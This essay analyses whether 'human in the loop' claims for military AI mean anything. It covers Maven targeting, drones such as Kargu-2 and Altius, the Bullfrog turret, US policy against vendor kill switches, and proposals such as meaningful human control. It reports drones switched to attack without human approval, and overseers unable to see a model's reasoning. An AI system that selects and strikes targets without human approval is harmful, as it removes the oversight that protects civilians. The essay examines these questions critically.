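Sankar said in October that the Pentagon had replaced Anthropic's models with ones from xAI, OpenAI and Google, along with open-weight models such as Nvidia's Nemotron. The developer of an open-weight model may know even less about how it is used, because anyone can download the model and run it without sending requests to the developer.

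### Whether the software should count as a weapon

*Defining Autonomy*, a CSIS paper, argues that software which selects targets and directs forces should fall under the definition of an autonomous weapon system in the Pentagon's directive. The paper notes that the directive's "select and engage" test doesn't depend on what a system is made of, but officials tend to apply it to the drone or missile. The paper's own definition would cover "any agent", whether it is inside a munition or is the software that commands one.

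The case for this is clearest with simple weapons. Suppose a program chooses a building from a list, sends a cruise missile the coordinates and launches it, with no person involved. An official who examined only the missile would find little autonomy in it, because the program made the choice that the directive is meant to govern. The CSIS researchers add that NSPM-11, the June 2026 memorandum that ordered the directive's revision, already treats AI as a stack of technologies and requires all of it to be controllable.

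Their argument is persuasive for that program, but it wouldn't make Maven an autonomous weapon as the military reportedly uses it, because a person selects the target and orders the strike. The researchers write that software will "soon" act without an operator in the loop, and they describe Maven as a tool for intelligence and targeting that doesn't yet direct thousands of drones. So the new definition wouldn't have changed how the process behind the Minab strike is classified.

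A second problem is that the proposal is too broad. It would include any agent in the military "whose actions can lead to a kill or to destruction", which, read literally, might cover a program that schedules fuel deliveries for bombers. If senior officials had to approve every update to such software, the Pentagon would either slow down enormously or start granting many exemptions.

The Pentagon could make a more modest change that might do more about cases like Minab, by treating software that recommends targets as part of a semi-autonomous weapon. The software would then need testing, and its operators would have to understand what it does and doesn't check, but it wouldn't need senior approval. Some officials may think the directive already allows this, since a weapon system can include the software that controls it. Stating it explicitly would at least settle whether targeting software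 has to pass any of the directive's tests.

### Whether a person can oversee reasoning they can't see

The neuroscientist Uri Maoz (2026) argues in *Why Having ‘Humans in the Loop’ in an AI War is an Illusion*, published by MIT Technology Review in April, that people don't really understand the inner workings of AI, so those who oversee it are "effectively flying blind". On this view, giving overseers more time wouldn't solve the problem, because they see a recommendation without the reasoning that produced it.

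Suppose a model recommends a warehouse as a target because trucks arrive there at night. An officer who knew that might realize that a bakery would fit the same pattern. If the screen shows only "probable weapons depot, 91%", the officer can't spot the bad inference. A written explanation may not help, since a language model can produce a plausible reason that has little to do with how it reached its answer.

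One reply is that people routinely check conclusions without seeing how someone reached them. A commander can't observe an analyst's reasoning, but can check the conclusion against independent evidence about the target, such as a new photograph of the warehouse. Much of Maven is also less opaque than Maoz's argument requires. Ranking aircraft by distance and fuel is ordinary arithmetic, and an engineer can trace every step.

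The Minab strike supports this reply. Officials attributed it to an old record, old images and a note in the wrong system, all of which a person could have found without understanding a neural network. Nothing in the reporting suggests that hidden machine reasoning caused the strike.

Maoz's objection is harder to answer when independent evidence is scarce. If a model infers from thousands of phone records and drone detections that a particular man is a commander, no photograph can confirm it, and a reviewer would need days to repeat the analysis. The reviewer then has to rely on the model's track record, which the military can't know unless it honestly investigates whether earlier strikes hit the right people.

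## Weapons that can run with or without human approval

Palantir's Louis Mosley said that a human always makes the ultimate decision about a Maven strike, but he called this "the current set-up", and that could change. Some drones and guns have software that could find a target and attack it without human approval. A person approves each of these weapons' strikes only because someone has switched that requirement on or ordered soldiers to follow it.

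### Capability, configuration and orders

A loop phrase may describe any of three things about a weapon:

- its capability, meaning what the hardware and software could do with every function switched on
- its configuration, meaning which functions are on for a particular customer or mission
- the user's orders, meaning what commanders allow their soldiers to do with it

A hypothetical drone has software that can recognize a tank and dive on it unaided. The maker ships it set to wait for human approval, and a brigade forbids its crews to change that setting. The maker could accurately call the drone "autonomous" because of its capability, or advertise a "human in the loop" because of its configuration. If the brigade later lifts its ban because of heavy jamming, a crew can use a tablet to switch the drone from semi-autonomous to autonomous operation.

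| | In this example | Who can change it | How long a change might take |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Finds tanks and dives on them unaided | The maker, or another firm with access to the software | Days to years |
| Configuration | Waits for approval | Whoever has access to the setting | Seconds |
| Orders | Crews must leave the setting alone | The buyer's commanders | One message |

A weapon's capability used to change slowly because it depended mostly on hardware. In Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), Gerald Mako of Cambridge University points out that militaries write rules for a weapon, buy it and then maintain it for years. A week after they approve it, a software update or new sensor could greatly expand what the weapon does.

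US Directive 3000.09 exempts semi-autonomous weapons from senior review only if they have no autonomous mode, even an unused one. A firm that wants this exemption therefore has a reason to leave the mode out.

### STM's changing description of the Kargu-2

The Kargu-2 is a small loitering munition with rotors, made by the Turkish firm STM. When STM launched it in 2017, Army Recognition's *Expodefensa 2017* (2017) described a drone that worked "in autonomous or manual modes to neutralize threats". Product text from June 2018, in MilitaryLeak's *KARGU Autonomous Rotary Wing Attack Drone* (2018), also listed both modes and advertised an "autonomous and precise hit" on targets such as vehicles and people. Neither description explained what the operator did in autonomous mode, so "autonomous" could have meant that the drone chose its target, or only that it steered itself toward one the operator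 had marked.

In March 2021 a United Nations panel of experts on Libya reported that drones or "lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted down supply convoys and retreating troops during fighting there the previous year. The panel said the autonomous weapons were programmed to attack without needing a data link to an operator, which it called a "fire, forget and find" capability.

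The panel did not establish that a machine had chosen and killed someone for the first time, although many people read its words that way. It described no particular strike in which a Kargu-2 selected its own target, and it identified no one killed by a Kargu-2. Because it wrote "or", remotely piloted drones might have carried out the attacks it had in mind. A missing data link wouldn't show that a drone chose its own target either, since an operator could have chosen the target before the link was lost. The word "find" suggests that the drones searched for themselves, but the panel didn't explain how it knew which functions were on in Libya. It may have inferred them from STM's earlier advertising of an autonomous mode.

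STM disputed the claim that its Kargu-2 drone had acted autonomously, according to Just Security. The firm maintains that an operator is meant to carry out the whole strike, but a Libyan unit could have used the drone differently.

STM's later brochures give the operator a much larger role. *Tactical Mini UAV Systems*, whose file name carries a timestamp from August 2021, describes the Kargu's strike as "fully performed by the operator, in line with the Man-in-the-Loop principle". STM still used the word "autonomous", but for the drone's navigation instead of its attack.

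The same brochure advertised functions that seem to conflict with that principle. It listed an optional sensor for the Kargu that homes in on radio transmitters. Its specifications included both "Automatic Target Selection" and "User-Assisted Target Selection In The Air", which suggests that a buyer could have targets chosen automatically or with a user's help. STM also offered software for carrying out missions without GPS or a radio link, and swarm software that could prioritize targets. These functions make it harder to read "man in the loop" as a limit on what the drone can do, though they don't prove that a Kargu could attack without approval.

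The wording for the radio sensor has since become clearer. STM's *KARGU*, a brochure timestamped May 2026, describes a sensor that "can autonomously detect" transmitters and a drone that attacks them "under man-in-the-loop control". Software finds the target, and a person controls the strike. The transmitters include the handheld controllers of enemy drone pilots, so choosing a signal can mean choosing a person to attack.

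STM's current product page, also called *KARGU*, repeats the 2021 sentence about the operator. According to the page, an operator uses the camera to steer the drone toward a transmitter that the sensor has found. Further up the page, STM describes work on a seeker that would fly to "a selected source" and dive on it, but doesn't say who selects the source.

For five years, STM has promised a man in the loop, with small changes of wording. This claim is more useful than "autonomous and manual modes" because it commits the firm to an answer about who carries out the strike. A buyer would still need to ask whether the software blocks an attack when no operator has approved the target, or whether the "principle" is only an instruction in the manual.

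### What Anduril's executives said about the Altius

Anduril's Altius is a drone that launches from a tube and unfolds its wings. The firm introduced versions with warheads in October 2022. In its announcement, quoted in Aviation Week's *Anduril Introduces Loitering Munition Warheads For Altius Drones*, Anduril said that the Altius "is autonomous", that one operator can control several, and that it had demonstrated "autonomous coordinated strike".

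Anduril's marketing put the operator "on the loop", but its executives described a larger role. According to Just Security, the chief executive said in 2023 that the operator makes the final call. Co-founder Trae Stephens made a similar point that February in the interview *Trae Stephens on the Ethics of AI Warfare* (2023), when the journalist Kara Swisher asked him whether a person, and not the AI, decides what is dangerous. "Yeah, absolutely," he replied. "You want a human in the loop on these decisions." Stephens was not the chief executive, so either two Anduril leaders said much the same thing that year or Just Security was referring to his interview and got his title wrong.

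On this evidence, soldiers used the Altius more restrictively than the label "on the loop" implied. Both descriptions can be true if the label refers to what the drone can do and the executives were describing how customers use it. However, the evidence about use comes from the manufacturer, and neither executive was describing how a particular unit used the drone.

The firm's founder, Palmer Luckey, told NPR that the drone has a "brain" that lets it find and identify targets and then fly into them (*He created Oculus headsets as a teenager. Now he makes AI weapons*, Michigan Public, 2024). The reporter explained that a crew can program the drone before takeoff to search for Russian tanks, after which it needs no guidance from a soldier. In the same article, chief executive Brian Schimpf said that AI weapons are "not about taking humans out of the loop" and should make human decision-makers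 more effective and accountable.

Luckey's selling point is hard to combine with an operator's final call, because a soldier can approve the tank a drone has found only over a working link, which a jammer can block. A drone operating without a link after launch can't receive that approval. Anduril may have been describing two configurations, or Schimpf may count the launch order as the human decision. The article doesn't report which configuration Ukrainian crews used.

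Foreign buyers can decide for themselves whether to require human approval. Taiwan sought up to 291 Altius-600Ms and has received the first batch, according to Janes. The drone has a range of 440 km, and in an invasion its operators would probably face intense jamming. Taiwan's commanders would then have a strong military reason to let the drones attack without approval, if the version they bought allows it. Taiwan's neighbors can learn very little about what would happen from an executive's account of how operators worked in 2023.

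### The Bullfrog gun turret

Allen Control Systems, a startup, makes a robotic gun turret called the Bullfrog. Its cameras detect a drone, software identifies and tracks it, and motors aim a machine gun. The Army and Navy already use the turret, and the Marine Corps chose it in July 2026 for an anti-drone system carried on two vehicles (Sampson, 2026, *US Marine Corps turns to AI-powered Bullfrog as drone threats expand*).

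Descriptions of the human role have varied:

- In March 2025 the firm argued that a UN resolution on autonomous weapons would not affect it, because it automates only the aiming and people remain in full control. A person presses a button to fire, according to Mathews (2025), in *Gun turret startup Allen Control Systems raises $30 million Series A round*.
- Sengupta, in *Allen Control Systems to supply Bullfrog weapon systems to South Korea, UAE*, an article for Janes, calls the turret "fully autonomous" with a human "on the loop".
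- The Defense Post's *Allen Control to Integrate Bullfrog Weapon System on Key US Army Vehicles* describes "autonomous or semi-autonomous modes, with human authorization required to fire".
- In July 2026 the technology site TechSpot reported that the turret presents targets to an operator, who has to approve firing.

These accounts put the human both in the loop and on it. If Sengupta is right about what the Bullfrog can do, the authorization The Defense Post describes must be a setting or a rule. But "autonomous mode" could mean only that the turret searches and aims by itself. The firm's public assurances of "full control" would fit either arrangement.

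Helsing has been more open, acknowledging to Calibre Defence that the HX-2's AI could technically decide to attack. Readers of that statement know that human approval is a choice and can ask who is able to reverse it.

The Bullfrog's users may have good reason to want an automatic mode. The weapon's most common version can hit targets up to 800 meters away, a distance that a drone flying at 100 km/h covers in about 29 seconds. If ten drones arrive together and an operator needs four seconds to approve each target, the approvals alone take 40 seconds, and some drones get through. Everything in the sky during such an attack may be a drone, although some could be friendly.

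The gun's permitted targets are another setting that matters. TechSpot noted that the firm's footage shows the Bullfrog switching from aerial objects to ground targets, and saw no software protections that would stop it from targeting people. This is weak evidence that none exist, because a promotional video can't show which restrictions the delivered version has. But the firm has ground uses in mind. Jeans, who profiled the company for Reuters, lists guarding the US-Mexico border among the possible jobs for a stationary Bullfrog.

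Co-founder Steve Simoni also told Jeans that "the future is Skynet, basically", referring to the AI that attacks humanity in the *Terminator* films, and that he wanted to supply such products to the government. Simoni plays a self-described "warlord" character to attract attention, so the remark is poor evidence about the turret's software, but it does show that the company's leaders have not treated human approval as a permanent feature of such weapons.

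### Who controls the setting after a sale

How much a vendor can promise depends on where in the product the approval requirement sits. The maker could:

- leave out the software that lets the weapon attack unaided, so that removing human approval would take new engineering
- include that software but lock it with a digital key that only the maker holds
- give the key to the buyer's defense ministry, which can then decide for all its units
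- put a switch on the operator's screen

A vendor could label all four products "human in the loop". The maker of either of the first two has some control over what a later commander can do. When the setting is a switch on the screen, human approval depends on the crew's orders and on whether anyone checks that the crew followed them. A tamper-proof record of every change to the setting wouldn't stop a strike, but it would help investigators.

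A disputed account from Ukraine shows how such a switch might work. Small Wars Journal describes a claim by Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, that became public in June 2026. He said that around mid-2024, Ukrainian forces near Chasiv Yar switched ten drones to a "Terminator mode", and that the drones cut their communications, searched for targets with onboard AI, and killed Russian soldiers without anyone approving the attacks.

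Kyiv has not confirmed this, and officially says it doesn't field weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. Kokhanovskyy works in the industry that would benefit from a reputation for such drones, and the account surfaced about two years after the supposed test. If the account is true, the same drones could have had a human in the loop on one flight and out of it on the next. Mako warns that drones flying without a link may leave no operator log or video, which would make it hard to prove afterward which mode they were in.

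### What US rules stop vendors from doing

The US government wants to prevent vendors from keeping a lock, after the sale, on software that American forces depend on, even if the lock is meant to protect human approval. NSPM-11, the White House memorandum that also ordered the revision of Directive 3000.09, tells agencies to use contract clauses or other means to ensure that no company or adversary can block the use of an AI system that US personnel depend on for their missions, disable or degrade it, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval.

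The sentence is somewhat unclear about whether government approval would make a vendor's off switch acceptable, or only its modifications. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) also applies the exception for prior approval to disabling and degrading. Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* has the same interpretation and summarizes the demand as no "kill switches". Under either interpretation, a firm with a secret off switch would break the rule even if it promised never to use it, because the memorandum forbids having the ability.

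The memorandum directs agencies to enforce this by terminating, as far as the law permits, contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, including subcontractors. Agency heads can grant exceptions for up to a year. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), takes the termination rule to cover AI companies that wish to limit how the government uses their products. That goes a little further than the text, which doesn't mention contract terms that merely forbid a use. But the phrase "prevent use" is broad, and officials could easily read it as the firm does.

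On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a policy that directly addresses such limits by requiring vendors to accept that the military may put their AI models to "any lawful use," according to the Arms Control Association. The dispute with Anthropic was over this demand.

A weapon can be used lawfully without human approval of each strike, because Directive 3000.09 doesn't require it. Hegseth can also rewrite the directive without Congress. The Senate committee's draft defense bill would put more of the standard into law, including the requirement for a fail-safe that enables manual control. If Congress passed it, using a weapon without the required features would be unlawful, so the vendor's contract would allow fewer uses.

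The memorandum and the contract terms cover different products. NSPM-11 uses a federal statute's definition of AI, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions toward goals people set. Target-recognition software clearly fits that definition, wherever it runs. Hegseth's order, as the Arms Control Association describes it, concerns vendors' AI models. That plainly includes the language models in Maven, but it is less clear whether it includes a small vision model built into a gun turret.

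| Product and user | NSPM-11's bar on vendor control | "Any lawful use" terms |
|---|---|---|
| Language models in Maven, US military | Yes | Yes |
| Palantir's Maven software, US military | Yes | Probably, at least for its AI models |
| Bullfrog, US Army, Navy and Marine Corps | Very likely | Unclear |
| Bolt-M, US Marine Corps | Very likely | Unclear |
| Bullfrog, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates | No | No |
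| Altius-600M, Taiwan | No | No |
| HX-2, Ukraine | No | No |
| Kargu, Turkey | No | No |

The "no" entries mean only that these American rules don't govern the foreign users' copies. A firm that sells the same software to everyone might still remove a lock from every copy to satisfy the Pentagon.

### What a vendor can still promise

NSPM-11 doesn't require a firm to build an autonomous mode. A company can still sell the Pentagon a drone that cannot attack without an operator's approval, and truthfully say so. QinetiQ can keep its policy against developing systems that fire without human intervention because the policy covers only what its own engineers build. The Pentagon could decline to buy the drone, or pay another firm to add the missing function if it has the necessary rights and access.

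A vendor's promise about how American forces will use a weapon that can already run without human approval is much weaker. If a commander turns off the approval requirement, the vendor can object, refuse further work or speak to Congress, but it can't lock the setting remotely. It also can't fix safety problems on its own. If it learns that its recognition software confuses ambulances with military trucks, it can tell the government and offer a fix, but it needs the government's approval before changing the software or shutting it down. Officials would have good reason to agree quickly, but the memorandum sets no deadline.

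The government has a good argument for this arrangement. Soldiers under attack can't have their gun stop working because a company dislikes the war, and an enemy who found a vendor's remote off switch could use it too. Voters can also replace a government, but not the people who run Anduril or Allen Control Systems. However, the vendor can no longer act as an independent check on the military, so any check has to come from the buyer's own rules and records.

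A vendor may have more power over weapons it sells outside the United States. NSPM-11 protects only systems that American personnel depend on, so Anduril could in principle sell Taiwan Altius drones with an approval requirement that only Anduril can remove. Taiwan would have to trust a foreign company to unlock them during an invasion, and it would probably refuse those terms for much the same reasons the White House did.

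## The dispute over loop language and the proposals to replace it

A firm can accurately advertise a "human in the loop" for a drone whose crew can switch off the approval requirement. Because the loop terms allow claims like this, some military lawyers and scholars have given up on them. *The End of the Loop*, by US Army lawyer DiNapoli (2026), makes the fullest case. DiNapoli wants the Pentagon to stop evaluating AI by whether a person is in or on a loop. Other writers defend autonomous weapons against their critics, but few of them defend the vocabulary.

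### Whether the terms reassure without informing

This complaint combines two claims: that the phrases leave out what a reader needs to know, and that readers feel reassured anyway.

Good evidence supports the first, since the right label depends on which loop the speaker means. Providence's *How Much Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons Is Necessary* (2024) makes this point about the AIM-120 missile, and DiNapoli makes it about cars with adaptive cruise control. A driver using it is in the loop for driving the car but only on the loop for keeping a safe distance from the car ahead.

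DiNapoli adds that the terms set no minimum standard for what the person does, so someone asleep at the switch would still count. This criticism applies to "on the loop". A sleeping operator would not count as "in the loop", at least as Human Rights Watch defined it in 2012, because they can't approve anything, but an operator who is awake and approves everything without looking would.

The evidence for the second claim is weaker. Providence describes Pentagon officials reassuring worried audiences at conference after conference that policy will always keep a human in the loop, though policy has never required one. Officials clearly expect the phrase to calm people, but nobody in this debate seems to have measured whether it does. A researcher could test the phrase's effect by giving people two drone brochures that differ only in whether they include it, then asking whether the drone can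 still attack after its radio link fails.

Even if both claims are right, the phrases can be informative when a speaker defines them. Israel Aerospace Industries' different labels for the Harpy and the Harop correspond to differences in the hardware. Wood (2026), a philosophical article on control over autonomous weapons, defines "in", "on" and "off the loop" at the start and then uses them without confusion, and a brochure could define them in two sentences.

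### The 99% argument

Some critics argue that a weapon can be 99% autonomous and still pass as human-controlled, because one button press keeps it out of the "fully autonomous" category. They assume that the rules apply only to fully autonomous weapons, and that 99% and 100% autonomy differ little in practice.

Schwarz and Renic, two scholars who study the ethics of war, offer some support for the second assumption. They cite a 2024 Bloomberg report that a Maven user could sign off on as many as 80 targets in an hour, or one every 45 seconds. They describe this kind of approval as a "mechanized task".

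The percentage of steps that software performs is a poor measure of control, because it doesn't show which steps the person performs. Suppose software performs 99 of the 100 steps in an attack, making the weapon 99% autonomous. The operator decides what the weapon attacks if the remaining step is to study a live picture and choose one vehicle, but may decide very little if it is to accept the next item on a list of 80.

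A more useful test is to imagine replacing the person with a machine that always presses "accept". If a reviewer rejects six targets from a list of 80, the machine would have added six strikes. The machine would have produced the same strikes as a reviewer who rejects none, although that reviewer may simply have found no mistakes because the list contained none.

The first assumption is the stronger part of the argument. Anthropic's and OpenAI's limits on autonomous weapons, for example, do not rule out software that ranks targets for an officer to approve. The argument is less effective against "human in the loop", which at least refers to a particular decision once someone has defined it.

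### Whether "on the loop" is a false compromise

Having a human on the loop seems to offer something to both the army and its critics, because the weapon doesn't wait for permission but a person can still stop it.

Schwarz and Renic note that people often present the arrangement as a middle ground. They say it is no panacea, a point they credit to the law professor Kevin Jon Heller, whose defense of autonomous weapons they otherwise reject. In his reply, *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025), Heller argues that people belong in the loop only if the weapon is untrustworthy, and that a supervisor who distrusts a trustworthy one makes the results worse. Schwarz and Renic worry instead that setting a machine's parameters in advance isn't the same as deciding to kill someone in the moment.

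Leins makes a more practical objection in *Seven Myths of Using the Term “Human on the Loop”*. She writes that someone on the loop will almost certainly be unable to pause, question the machine and stop it the way Stanislav Petrov could. Petrov, a Soviet officer, judged in 1983 that a warning of American missiles was false. He had an advantage over most people who supervise weapons, because the warning system couldn't launch a counterattack by itself while he thought.

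DiNapoli dislikes the term but defends this kind of supervision well. Someone overseeing a swarm may be unable to stop a particular strike but can halt the swarm after seeing something go wrong. He compares this to making popcorn in a microwave, where the cook doesn't control each kernel but can turn off the oven when the popcorn starts to burn.

Whether that helps depends on the pace of the attack. Suppose 20 drones strike 30 seconds apart and the first one hits a bus. A supervisor who finds out and halts the swarm just under two minutes later can still stop 16 of them. If all 20 strike within a minute, the supervisor can't stop any. In both cases the people on the bus are already dead, so the supervisor can at most prevent the mistake from happening again.

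"False compromise" therefore seems too strong a term when a few drones with working radios attack slowly, but it is about right when many drones attack fast or when jamming is heavy.

### Whether loop language weakens accountability

DiNapoli argues that loop language draws attention to the operator and away from the people who designed and tested the system. He borrows a term from the researcher Madeleine Elish, who calls an operator in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

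DiNapoli's main example is the August 2017 accident near Singapore in which the destroyer USS John S. McCain turned into the path of a tanker and ten sailors died. The Navy blamed the crew's complacency and poor knowledge of their equipment, and charged the captain with homicide. Civilian investigators at the National Transportation Safety Board later found that the design of the ship's touch-screen steering system had made the crew's errors more likely. Steering control had passed from one station to another by accident, which confused the crew. He quotes reporting that nobody responsible for developing or deploying the system faced any known consequences.

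The case is good evidence that institutions blame the nearest operator, but weak evidence that loop language makes them do it. Navies held captains responsible for collisions long before anyone wrote about humans in loops, and the Pentagon might well have blamed Patriot crews for "operator error" in 2003 whatever it called their role.

A defense vendor that advertises "the operator makes the final decision" has identified the person to blame before anything goes wrong. A named approver is better for accountability than none, but problems arise when investigators look no further than that person.

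DiNapoli proposes asking who controlled each stage. In his example, a commander sends a drone to attack a man in a blue hat within a small area, and it kills a civilian. If several men there wore blue hats, the fault lies mainly with the commander and the intelligence staff. If the software mistook a yellow hat for a blue one, the fault may lie with the designers and testers. If the software could never tell the colors apart and the commander didn't know, the people who trained the drone's operators may be responsible. Investigators would need good records to tell these cases apart, and a vendor could help by publishing the software's known weaknesses.

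### Heller and Wood's case for autonomous weapons

Heller (2023) argues that critics compare autonomous weapons with an idealized soldier who sees accurately, reasons calmly and judges well. Real soldiers are tired, frightened and biased, and decades of psychological research show that people decide badly under such conditions. Heller expects autonomous weapons to eventually follow the laws of war better than soldiers do.

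In his 2025 reply, Heller says a state may use an autonomous weapon in a given situation only if it can prove that the weapon follows the law at least as well as human soldiers would, a condition critics sometimes overlook. He thinks the weapons may meet this condition fairly soon in the air and at sea, but perhaps never in close fighting in a crowded city. He also points out that much of the law depends on things a camera can see, such as a uniform or raised hands, and not on anyone's intentions.

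Schwarz and Renic reply that Heller has compared flawed humans with an ideal machine. They have a point about his evidence. He had cited a technology company's claim of 94.78% accuracy in recognizing objects, and a promotional video for a weapon detector for places such as shopping malls and hotels. The detector's maker said it was nearly 95% certain. Heller accepts that readers should be skeptical of corporate claims, and says states must not leave the legal review of weapons to companies.

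His rule is easier to defend after this exchange than his prediction. If an autonomous weapon killed fewer civilians than soldiers would, its opponents would have to explain why the extra deaths were worth accepting. Schwarz and Renic answer that a machine can't understand the value of a life, which is true but may not persuade the families of the people who would have lived. It is hard to find out whether a weapon would kill fewer civilians, because the state that wants to use it will usually also run the tests.

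Wood thinks a weapon that nobody supervises after launch can still be under human control if the people who send it understand its weaknesses and plan around them. His example is an anti-tank weapon that uses radar, sound and ground vibrations, and can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer. Its users could keep it away from farms and construction sites, send it at night when farmers are unlikely to be driving, or require several sensors to agree before it attacks. Wood borrows Sean Welsh's distinction between the "firing loop" and the "policy loop", in which people set the rules the weapon follows.

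The argument assumes that users act in good faith and know what they are doing, and that the weapon doesn't learn new behavior in the field. Wood says the argument isn't a case for using such weapons, which may be wrong for other reasons. He is more worried about some targeting software, because an officer who defers to its recommended target has handed over the decision, even if the officer presses the button. By contrast, a soldier who sets the limits for an autonomous drone has used it to carry out the soldier's own decision.

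This seems right, but it makes "control" a low standard. In Wood's view, someone who fires a gun blindly into the air is criminally negligent but still has meaningful control over the gun. A brochure could therefore promise this kind of control over a weapon that an army uses recklessly. The promise would help establish who was responsible for a death, but it would not make the death less likely.

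### The case for leaving the words alone

Heller and Wood defend autonomy, and neither gives vendors a reason to keep loop phrases in their advertising. If Heller is right, a human in the loop could sometimes be a defect that a careful buyer would pay to remove.

The best defense of the vocabulary is that military buyers learn what a weapon does from specifications and test reports, so a vague slogan on a brochure does them little harm. DiNapoli's account of American testing lends this some support. Testers fired more than 1.5 million rounds to evaluate the Army's new rifle, machine gun and ammunition, and soldiers spent over 20,000 hours on trials. The law also requires the Pentagon's testing director to report to Congress on whether such tests were adequate.

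The defense works less well for other buyers. Heller expects less powerful states to buy some autonomous weapons "off the rack", and these states may not have a large testing organization. It also works less well for targeting software. DiNapoli cites a senior Army legal adviser on three AI tools from a 2020 exercise. The tools compiled data, generated target coordinates and matched weapons to targets. None was a weapon system, so Directive 3000.09 didn't govern them. Legislators, investors and journalists usually can't see a specification, so the slogan may be most of the information they have.

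### Meaningful human control

Several writers want to replace loop language with a better phrase. The oldest proposed replacement is "meaningful human control", which Richard Moyes of the British campaign group Article 36 coined in 2013. Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Filling the Empty Box*, credit the group with making the idea central to the debate about autonomous weapons.

Definitions of meaningful human control differ in ways that affect products. DiNapoli compares four. In 2014 the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics, asked for full awareness of the target area, enough time to deliberate, and a way to abort the attack quickly. A year later the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, asked for informed decisions, enough information to judge whether the attack is lawful, and proper testing and training. It didn't ask for a way to intervene,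 which the definitions from Article 36 and the International Committee of the Red Cross require.

Suppose an operator confirms a truck as the target, the radio link fails, and the drone completes its attack. The drone would not meet the robot arms committee's definition of "meaningful human control" because nobody could abort the attack, but it could meet the think tank's. A firm advertising "meaningful human control" could choose the definition that suited its product, so it would have to state in its brochure which one it meant.

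DiNapoli's own definition is looser. Control is generally meaningful if a person "maintains the ability to understand and shape its outcomes", whether while designing and testing the system, operating it or supervising it. More control at one stage can make up for less at another. He thinks American practice already resembles this, despite the official preference for the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment". An essay from the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law also treats human control broadly, as the structures people create to manage the conduct of war.

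The broad version usefully includes designers, who matter a great deal, but it might add very little in a brochure. Every manufacturer tests its weapons, so a firm could present those tests as human control over a drone that picks its own targets. The claim would be useful only if the firm published what the tests covered and how often the software failed.

### "Mindful" instead of "meaningful"

Holland Michel (2026) blames the word "meaningful" in "meaningful human control" for part of the diplomatic deadlock in *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons* (*Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*). He finds the word too vague, and also too passive because a user could satisfy it by having a kill switch and never touching it. He proposes "mindful human control", which would require the user to be present, conscious and undistracted, and to think about their own biases and tiredness.

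Mindfulness covers the operator's attention, which most of the other wording misses. An operator can have every necessary button and still not be paying attention. Holland Michel calls mindfulness measurable, but that is doubtful, since an investigator can check whether a stop button worked far more easily than whether a soldier's mind wandered. He also writes that nobody can rush a mindful act. If so, a ship's gun that must fire within seconds can hardly meet the standard, even when it is protecting the crew.

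His most useful suggestion for a vendor is that the software could refuse to accept an approval until the user had checked other sources for civilians near the target. A vendor can truthfully advertise this function and a buyer can test it, whereas a vendor can't promise that its customers will be mindful.

### Meaningful human command

*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) would replace control with command. It would extend mission command, a practice in many Western armies, to machines. In mission command, a commander explains a mission's purpose and limits, and subordinates decide how to carry it out. Kate Devitt had introduced the term "meaningful human command" in 2023 for a somewhat different idea, in which people write instructions in advance for what a machine may do, much as patients do for their medical care.

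The approach appeals to armies because command doesn't depend on a constant radio link, and everyone already knows that a commander is responsible for a mission. The example Hepworth and colleagues use also shows the risk. A commander sends an uncrewed vehicle to carry a wounded soldier to a field hospital. If a detour would add more than 5% to the journey, the vehicle must notify the commander and recommend what to do. A fallen tree forces a 7% detour, but the vehicle's message doesn't get through. The vehicle takes the detour anyway, and the commander approves it afterward.

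Seven percent of an hour's journey is about four minutes, and most people would want an ambulance to make that choice, but it would be a bad precedent for an armed drone. If the drone followed a tank outside its approved area and struck it beside a school, the commander's later approval would change nothing for the people there. A brochure that promised "meaningful human command" would need to list which limits the machine may never exceed and which it may relax when it can't contact anyone.

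New phrases continue to appear. Hepworth and colleagues note that the United Nations expert group on autonomous weapons now uses the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Losing the Loop*, propose a model of "human operational involvement". A vendor could adopt either phrase without changing a product or disclosing anything new about it.

### An illustrative disclosure

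A firm could instead publish the facts that the phrases leave out. The table illustrates this for an imaginary anti-tank drone, the Sample-1, and all its figures are invented. The drone has two modes, and the maker delivers it in confirm mode with search mode locked.

| Question | Confirm mode | Search mode |
|---|---|---|
| Who selects the target? | The operator marks one vehicle on live video. Software may suggest vehicles. | The software. The operator approves only the search. |
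| What if the operator does nothing? | No attack | The drone attacks |
| Limit on area | The marked vehicle only | 2 km by 2 km |
| Limit on time | An approval expires after two minutes | 15 minutes |
| Target type | Any vehicle the operator marks | Tracked armored vehicles. In tests, the software mistook 3 bulldozers in 100 for tanks. |
| Link lost before an attack | Flies back and lands | Keeps searching until time runs out |
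| Link lost during an attack | Continues, with no recall for up to 50 seconds | Continues, with no recall for up to 50 seconds |
| Target lost during an attack | Breaks off and ditches in a preset area | Searches again within the same limits |
| Drones per operator | 3 | 10, with no review of each target |
| Who can change the mode? | The buyer's defense ministry, before launch, with a digital key | The same |

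While the link works, the operator can call off an attack in either mode until about two seconds before impact. Neither the crew nor the maker can change the mode after delivery. The drone records every change.

The 50 seconds is how long the drone takes, at 30 meters a second, to cover 1,500 meters, the longest distance from which it can begin an attack. The limit of three drones is based on the assumption that each needs a 30-second judgment every five minutes, which keeps the operator busy 30% of the time. Jamming can shift the drone's estimate of its position by up to 150 meters, so in search mode the software keeps the drone 150 meters inside every edge of the approved area, leaving a square of 1.7 km by 1.7 km.

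The firm could still use the loop terms as headings. The Sample-1 has a human in the loop in confirm mode. In search mode, the human is on the loop until the radio link fails and out of the loop after that.
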